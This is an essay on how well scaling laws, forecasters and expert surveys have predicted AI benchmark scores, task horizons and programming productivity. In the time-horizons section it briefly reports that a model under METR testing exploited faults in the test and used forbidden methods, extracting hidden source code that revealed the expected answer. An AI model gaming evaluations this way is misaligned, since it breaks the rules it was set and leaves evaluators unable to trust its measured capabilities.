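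In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, exact matching and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grading gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. If that probability rises from 24% to 28% while that of the leading wrong option falls from 27% to 25%, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used instead, would fall only from about 0.58 to 0.52. On tests where the performance of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

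Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was improving while the ordinary scores were still flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long chain of correct steps. The reply attributes many of those jumps to the all-or-nothing grading of multiple-choice tests.

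Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that many abilities improve gradually rather than appearing suddenly, but this helps forecasters less than it seems to. A person using a model for sums needs the whole answer to be right, so the score that matters to them is exact match, which does rise abruptly. To predict when it will rise, a forecaster would have to know in advance how accuracy per step will improve on that particular task, and they cannot infer this from the overall loss.

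*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models place on wrong options. A larger model may give the right answer a probability of 35%, compared with a smaller model's 25%, and still get the question wrong because the probability of a wrong answer has risen to 40%. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities.

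Better scoring has not removed every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that training runs differing only in their random starting point can fall into two separate groups, so a skill may be strong in one run and weak in another. Part of the dispute is also about what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, and such an ability can still improve gradually.

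### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the clearest successes of scaling laws. Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code, using only models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming skill, as measured by HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The published graph, which covers the third-easiest group, shows a close match between the prediction and the result. OpenAI reports that four of the other five predictions were nearly as good, but that GPT-4 did worse than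 predicted on the easiest group.

This is evidence that developers can sometimes predict a model's skills as well as its loss. The method worked for problems that smaller models occasionally solved, because OpenAI could extrapolate from their success rate. It could not be applied to problems the smaller models never solved, which are the ones where a new ability would show up.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result, but GPT-4 did much better. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, GPT-4 also scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. The report does not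 include an advance prediction of that result.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

Outsiders could attempt something similar with published figures. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden plotted the benchmark results for eight sizes of GPT-3 against each model's loss. He rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 100 meant the best possible performance, then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves. He extended these to larger models by estimating their loss with the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues. Scores on most kinds of task had improved at similar rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models.

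Finnveden thought models were unlikely to beat many of these benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in computation. He preferred the S-curves as a middle guess, but expected them to be too low more often than too high. OpenAI later published results for GPT-4 on four of the tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose a sensible ending | 85.5% | 95.3% | 94 |
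| ARC: school science questions | 85.2% | 96.3% | 95 |
| WinoGrande: work out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% | 75 |
| DROP: reading with arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 | 81 |

The last column follows his method but treats a perfect score as the best possible, which is probably a little harsh, since some benchmark questions have no clear answer. By March 2023, GPT-4 had close to perfect scores on two of the four tests. PaLM had already reached about 85% on both ARC and WinoGrande in 2022, with only eight times GPT-3's computation.

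His remark about the next hundredfold increase therefore looks too cautious for HellaSwag and ARC, and more reasonable for the other two. We can't be sure, because OpenAI did not disclose how much computation GPT-4 used, and these four are a small part of the tests he used. He was right about the general direction, and his warning that the S-curves might be too low was sensible.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) supports the general approach. Across 36 model sizes and a 100,000-fold range of computation, overall performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU rose fairly smoothly, following an S-curve. An average over many tests is easier to extrapolate than any one of them because the variations in individual tests partly cancel out.

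None of these methods predicts how people will use a model. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 forecasts, Gwern correctly predicted that larger training runs would keep producing better models. He also predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to the models. ChatGPT's success pushed the companies into doing so, and he later called this his most important wrong prediction.

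### Computation at answer time

The curves of 2020 to 2023 relate performance to training computation, most of it in pre-training. That was a fair simplification for GPT-4, because OpenAI found that later training on human feedback made little difference to its exam results. Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, get further training that rewards correct answers, and they work through a problem at length before replying. Two models with the same pre-training loss can therefore perform very differently.

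Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its results on math word problems only once the model had about 100 billion parameters. Anyone who tried the technique only on small models would have concluded that it was useless.

The amount of computation used at answer time can also change a score without any change to the model. In the ten-step example, a model with 90% accuracy per step gets 35% of its answers right. If it can try three times, its errors are independent, and it has some way to recognize a correct answer, its success rate rises to about 73%. Checking a proof or running a program can sometimes identify a correct answer, but there is no equivalent test for an essay. Longer reasoning may not always help either. The subtitle of *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) calls the gains from it a "mirage".

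Researchers have started to extend the old formulas to tasks closer to ordinary use. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the context a model receives with the task. A useful forecast of a benchmark score now has to specify the test conditions, including how much computation the model may use for each answer and how many attempts it gets.

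## Forecasts of test scores

Researchers can predict a benchmark score with a formula, or they can ask people who know the field or have good forecasting records to estimate it in advance. They have run several exercises of the second kind since 2016. The forecasters mostly underestimated scores on mathematics and exam questions, and in the best-known case the actual score was four times the forecast.

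### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, the 57-subject exam. The other two tested video recognition and robustness, which is whether a program still recognizes an image after someone has altered it slightly to fool it. Some 60 to 70 people made forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave probabilities for a range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check how unlikely they had thought each result.

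| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress on MATH was much faster than forecasters expected, as Steinhardt said in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly bold. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Robustness was the only measure that fell short of its forecast, by just four points.

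The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50% in one step. Google published it on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a slight overestimate. This doesn't excuse the forecasters, who had given almost no chance to a score near 50%, but it shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on a single date when records move in jumps.

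Better-paid forecasters were surprised too. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the team had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) puts these results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, both close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two published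 methods would give about 74%.

He had also assumed, from hallway conversations, that AI researchers would forecast worse than professional forecasters, but he changed his mind. When researchers had to write down probabilities with a little money at stake, they did fairly well, though he suspects that those who volunteer are better than average.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists who had done well in earlier tournaments, and others were domain experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*,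 covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Four of the AI outcomes surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened and the resulting Brier score.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
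| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both averages are far worse than the 0.25 baseline. The comparison is a little unfair, because the list includes only things that happened, so a person who said 90% to every question would score very well. Treating each benchmark question as a yes-or-no event is also a simplification, because the questions asked for a range of scores. The four mistakes are hardly separate, since a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them.

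Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

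The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events, which did not happen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that predicting no change can work well until something changes. He imagines a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year and happens once, in the fiftieth year. A forecaster who says 0% every year has a perfect record for the first 49 years, while one who correctly says 2% has a slightly worse one. Even after all fifty years, the second forecaster's total Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.98 compared with 1.00 (lower is better).

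Experts may have come closer than superforecasters on AI questions such as MATH because they expect more progress, not because they understand AI better. The same optimism made experts less accurate on climate technology. Climate experts forecast that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts also missed by more on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to fall further than it did.

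*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests giving the kinds of forecaster who best predict AI progress more weight on longer-range questions. The tournament offers little support for this so far, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100.

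### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers and notes that they expected machines to reach many of the milestones within a decade, so the reliability of the forecasts could be checked by then.

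Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked researchers' forecasts of AI milestones with the help of judges. By his count, six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. They expected it to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it could do so by 2021. They expected it to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds in 2020, but it still had not done so by mid-2023. That was the only result outside the researchers' 90% range.

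Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different researchers, and this time the forecasts looked very poor. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. No milestones came later than forecast, but this means little because the earliest date on the new list was 2024, so none could have been late by the time Alexander wrote.

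AI had already reached some of the milestones in the 2022 survey. A program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the panel expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. Respondents might have suspected a trick when asked about something AI had already done, or assumed that they had misunderstood the question. But Alexander also looked at five milestones that AI had not yet reached, so this confusion could not have arisen. The researchers expected them to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey.

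The 2016 panel was probably lucky that its answers happened to be right. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, so an achievement that seemed seven years off in 2016 still seemed four years off in 2022. Alexander suspects that people partly choose a number to convey how hard a task feels, so they say a moderately hard task is five to ten years away whenever they are asked.

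The wording of the questions had an even larger effect. Grace asked some researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. The two questions are nearly the same, but the answers were 45 and 122 years away. It also mattered whether she asked for a year or a probability. Researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images said 2020. When asked for the chance that it could do so by 2026, they also said 50%, though a consistent answer would have been much higher. Alexander's explanation is that most of them had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot.

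The most distant milestone on the 2016 list was proving new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, which the researchers expected in 2066. The 2022 panel brought this forward to 2037. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new machine proofs, the forecaster thought the prediction had plainly failed, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous, though even that makes the 2066 forecast look very late.

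The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar mistake in January 2023, when he bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour-economics midterm. GPT-4 got an A that March, and Caplan lost the bet years before the deadline.

### Virology, coding and task length

More recent panels had seen all this and could have corrected for it. On some questions they still came out too low.

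For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when a model would match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that, on that test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

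The institute now runs a standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

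Five years of expected progress came in a few weeks, but a reader's comment on the report points out that the set had only 15 hard problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% means about two, so they were off by about three problems, and the model might easily have solved one or two fewer on another set. The low median was also far from a consensus, since a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

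Forecasts of task length have also been too low. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes successfully half the time. The Planned Obsolescence forecaster made a prediction for software tasks in mid-January 2026 and by early March thought it was clearly too conservative. This is only one person's forecast, but the forecaster had a well-known trend to extend.

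### Forecasts that were too high

Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting basic molecular biology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% without models (about five people) and 5.2% with them (about four).

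The trial was small enough to have missed a modest benefit, but the 27% forecast would have meant about 21 successes, and there were four. The superforecasters came closest, forecasting 16% for the group with models, while the virologists, who knew the work best, forecast 40%. So within one field, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how well people using models would do in the lab.

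The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, ran a broader test by asking 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. They were not a representative sample. Most came through social media or the publication's newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

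| Measure | Latest figure when forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
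| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. They also overestimated public concern. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder forecasts than the others, at least on FrontierMath, but were no more accurate overall.

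Epoch AI found the overestimate for SWE-bench Verified slightly puzzling, since it had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the questions were faulty. A later audit by OpenAI suggests that the forecasters may have misjudged the test more than the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, enough to limit a model that hadn't seen the problems before to a score of roughly 84%. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would help them pass even the faulty tests.

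### Why the forecasts were low

One common explanation for the low forecasts is anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen. A participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the Persuasion Tournament said in a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 results that Hypermind showed forecasters the current scores, which probably lowered the less informed forecasters' predictions. Consistent with this, forecasters expected MATH to rise by 6 points in the first year, and it rose by 43. The following July they expected MMLU to rise by 5 points, and it rose by 19. But Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter, so some of their apparent confidence came from that limit.

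Anchoring explains the AI Digest results much less well. Some respondents started from an outdated SWE-bench Verified score of 55%, yet the group still forecast 88%. These forecasters knew how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen, but they were also unusually ready to believe in rapid progress. It is therefore hard to say whether people have learned from the earlier misses or the survey simply attracted respondents with higher expectations.

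Outdated information can distort forecasts just as anchoring can. In the first stage of the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and Steinhardt thinks many of them hadn't allowed for it. The AI experts were more likely to have heard about it, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The AI Digest survey also gave respondents a revenue figure that was months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while respondents had expected it to double or triple.

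New methods account for the most abrupt misses. When Steinhardt's forecasters made their MATH predictions, the published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step prompting. Minerva later combined training on mathematical text with step-by-step answers and a majority vote among many attempts. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have missed the effect of these changes. Around the time of the AI Digest survey, the reasoning model o3 also raised the best FrontierMath score abruptly, from 2% to 24%.

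A forecaster can allow for new methods without knowing which will work. In July 2022 Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and guessed how much each might add, without assuming that all of them would happen. He later estimated roughly that about 8 points of the gain came from training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and 11 from GPT-4's greater size, larger body of training text and better balance between the two. He also estimated that the score fell by one point because GPT-4 had less specialized mathematical training than Minerva. His forecast of the total was close, even though he had forgotten that models would train on more text as they grew and that a new model could be worse in some respects.

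Those 11 points are roughly the gain that came from spending. Spending was easier to foresee than a new training method, but forecasters were slow to factor it in. Alexander describes how, in April 2022, after Google published PaLM, the Metaculus forecast for a fairly undemanding version of general AI moved to a much earlier date. One forecaster explained that Google could now turn its "vast funds" into better models almost automatically, though the scaling formulas were already two years old.

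Putting spending into a model explicitly does not settle the matter either. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, estimated when somebody would be willing to pay for enough computation to train an AI as capable as a person, and arrived at 2052. Two years later she moved her estimate to 2040, partly because she had overestimated the cost of computation and partly because GPT models had impressed her. (She had also lowered the bar for what counted.)

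New methods seem to best explain why forecasters missed the 2022 MATH score, and spending explains more of what followed. Wider ranges would have made the forecasters' errors less embarrassing in both cases. Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts gave almost the same median MATH forecast for 2024, about 80%. But he gave a 5% chance of a score above 97.5%, while they gave the same chance of a score above 95%. He credits his wider range to practice at calibration, since most beginners make their ranges too narrow.

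### Where the benchmarks stand now

Many of these tests are nearly obsolete. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores can no longer be used to measure progress or tell the models apart. Epoch AI's mathematics page, *AI in math*, lists a May 2026 article titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", and MATH and MMLU belong to that older generation.

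FrontierMath stayed difficult for only a little longer. Its hardest section, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the 40.7% in the AI Digest table is not strictly comparable with later scores. SWE-bench Verified is now useful mainly as a cautionary example of faulty tests.

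Language models are now tested on forecasting itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions generated from economic, financial and other data. One system has since ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that it has few comparisons of its own. It also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have beaten the models by a large margin in every quarterly contest.

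Replacing a saturated test has become difficult. The Epoch AI article of May 2026 argues that designers must now give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform the models. Longer tasks and answers that are harder to grade would make the tests more like ordinary work, but would also make forecasts of the scores harder to settle.

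## From test scores to dependable work

Most benchmarks consist of short, separate questions, so a mistake loses a model one mark and doesn't affect the next question. In ordinary work, a programmer who misreads a request in the morning can spend the rest of the day building the wrong thing. This is one reason a model with nearly full marks on a test can still be hard to rely on, and why some forecasts overestimated how useful models would be even in years when test scores rose faster than forecast.

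### How small errors add up

As with the ten-step answers discussed earlier, a model's chance of completing a task falls with every step it has to get right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
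| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting a model's error rate on each step to a tenth lets it do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a test made up of single steps, a model that is right 99% of the time scores almost the same as one that is right 99.9% of the time, but the first would fail almost two-thirds of hundred-step tasks and the second about a tenth. A benchmark on which models already score near the maximum can therefore hide large gains in usefulness.

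These figures hold only if the model never corrects a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step is in effect 99.9%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Much of models' progress on longer tasks seems to have come this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research group METR, attributes that progress mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

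### Time horizons

METR tests how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time skilled people need. It times people on a set of software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. The model may finish a task much faster than a person would.

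The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in early 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks can measure, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam.

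Taking 16 and 4 hours as exact, the type of curve METR uses has a simple form. The odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task, t, so the probability is

$$p(t) = \frac{16}{16 + t}$$

The model's odds of completing a four-hour task are 16 to 4, or 80%. For it to succeed 99% of the time, the task would have to take a person only about ten minutes. That last figure is only an illustration, because it extrapolates the curve well beyond the two points it is based on, but it shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over two days' work without checking it.

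The measurements are also very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR's summary of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) reports that the model's horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated its attempts to exploit faults in the test or use forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described models' abilities as getting harder to measure.

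A more serious limitation is that the test tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a task was done well. Naam compares METR's benchmark with records OpenAI and Google have published of their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, at 80% success, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

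Those ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons indirectly, from models' scores on a general index of ability, and raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap also arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code might be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a threefold or fourfold gap, and the staff of an AI company should be about as good at using these models as anyone.

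### METR's trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI saves programmers time by allowing it for some jobs and forbidding it for others. They ran the study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, for METR with 16 programmers. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve, and had contributed to them for an average of five years. They listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing faults and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each job. Most of those who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

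The jobs took the programmers 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while machine-learning experts had expected a cut of 38% and economists 39%. When the study was over, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence against a large time saving than for a slowdown of any particular size. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible explanations they examined. Many of the likely causes were specific to people who already knew a large, demanding project very well, and the researchers warned against applying the result to other programmers or later tools. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time may be the more useful finding, because so much of the other evidence about AI at work consists of people's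 own estimates of the time it saves them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and newer tools. This time AI seemed to save the returning programmers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from a 38% saving to a 9% loss for the returning programmers and from a 15% saving to a 9% loss for the new ones.

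The larger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more programmers were declining to take part in the trial, and that between 30% and 50% of those who did had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial was therefore missing many of the jobs on which AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from taking part. Some programmers were running several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

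METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout. The refusals are good evidence that programmers have adopted AI but weaker evidence that it saves them time, since those in the first trial also liked the tools and misjudged how the tools affected their speed.

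### Who writes the code

In March 2025, at about the time of the first METR trial, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast about programming with an unusually short deadline. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

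The later of the two deadlines for 90% was September 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, which greatly affects whether the forecast counts as correct. The most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's. In an interview about seven months after the forecast, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly".

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written at about that time by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concludes that he was probably wrong even about his own company. It draws on his statements and on private conversations with staff. It estimates that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company's total would also be closer to 90% if it counted all useful code, including scripts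 that someone runs once and throws away.

Anthropic claimed higher shares of AI-written code in 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months and put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a lower figure, more than 80% of merged code in May. Both figures are self-reported, and the gap suggests they measure different things.

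Researchers outside Anthropic have measured AI use in programming in several ways. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written Python functions, which are small units of code, and applied it to more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes, on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for traces of AI tools in the public projects of 224 organizations that develop AI, specifically in pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had access to the records of a single software company that was very keen on AI.

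| Whose code | Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | Merged lines | About 50% (Redwood Research's estimate) |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Not specified | "Pretty much 100%" (self-reported) |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged code | Over 80% (self-reported) |
| The company He and colleagues studied, April 2026 | Pull requests the company labels as AI-written | About 90% |
| US programmers on GitHub | Python functions | 29% |
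| 224 organizations that develop AI | Pull requests with traces of AI | 17% |
| All of GitHub, early 2026 | Commits by Claude Code alone | About 4% |

The last three figures are not directly comparable with the others. AI-written code often leaves no trace, so 17% is a minimum, and the 4% excludes every rival tool. Even so, all three are far below 90%.

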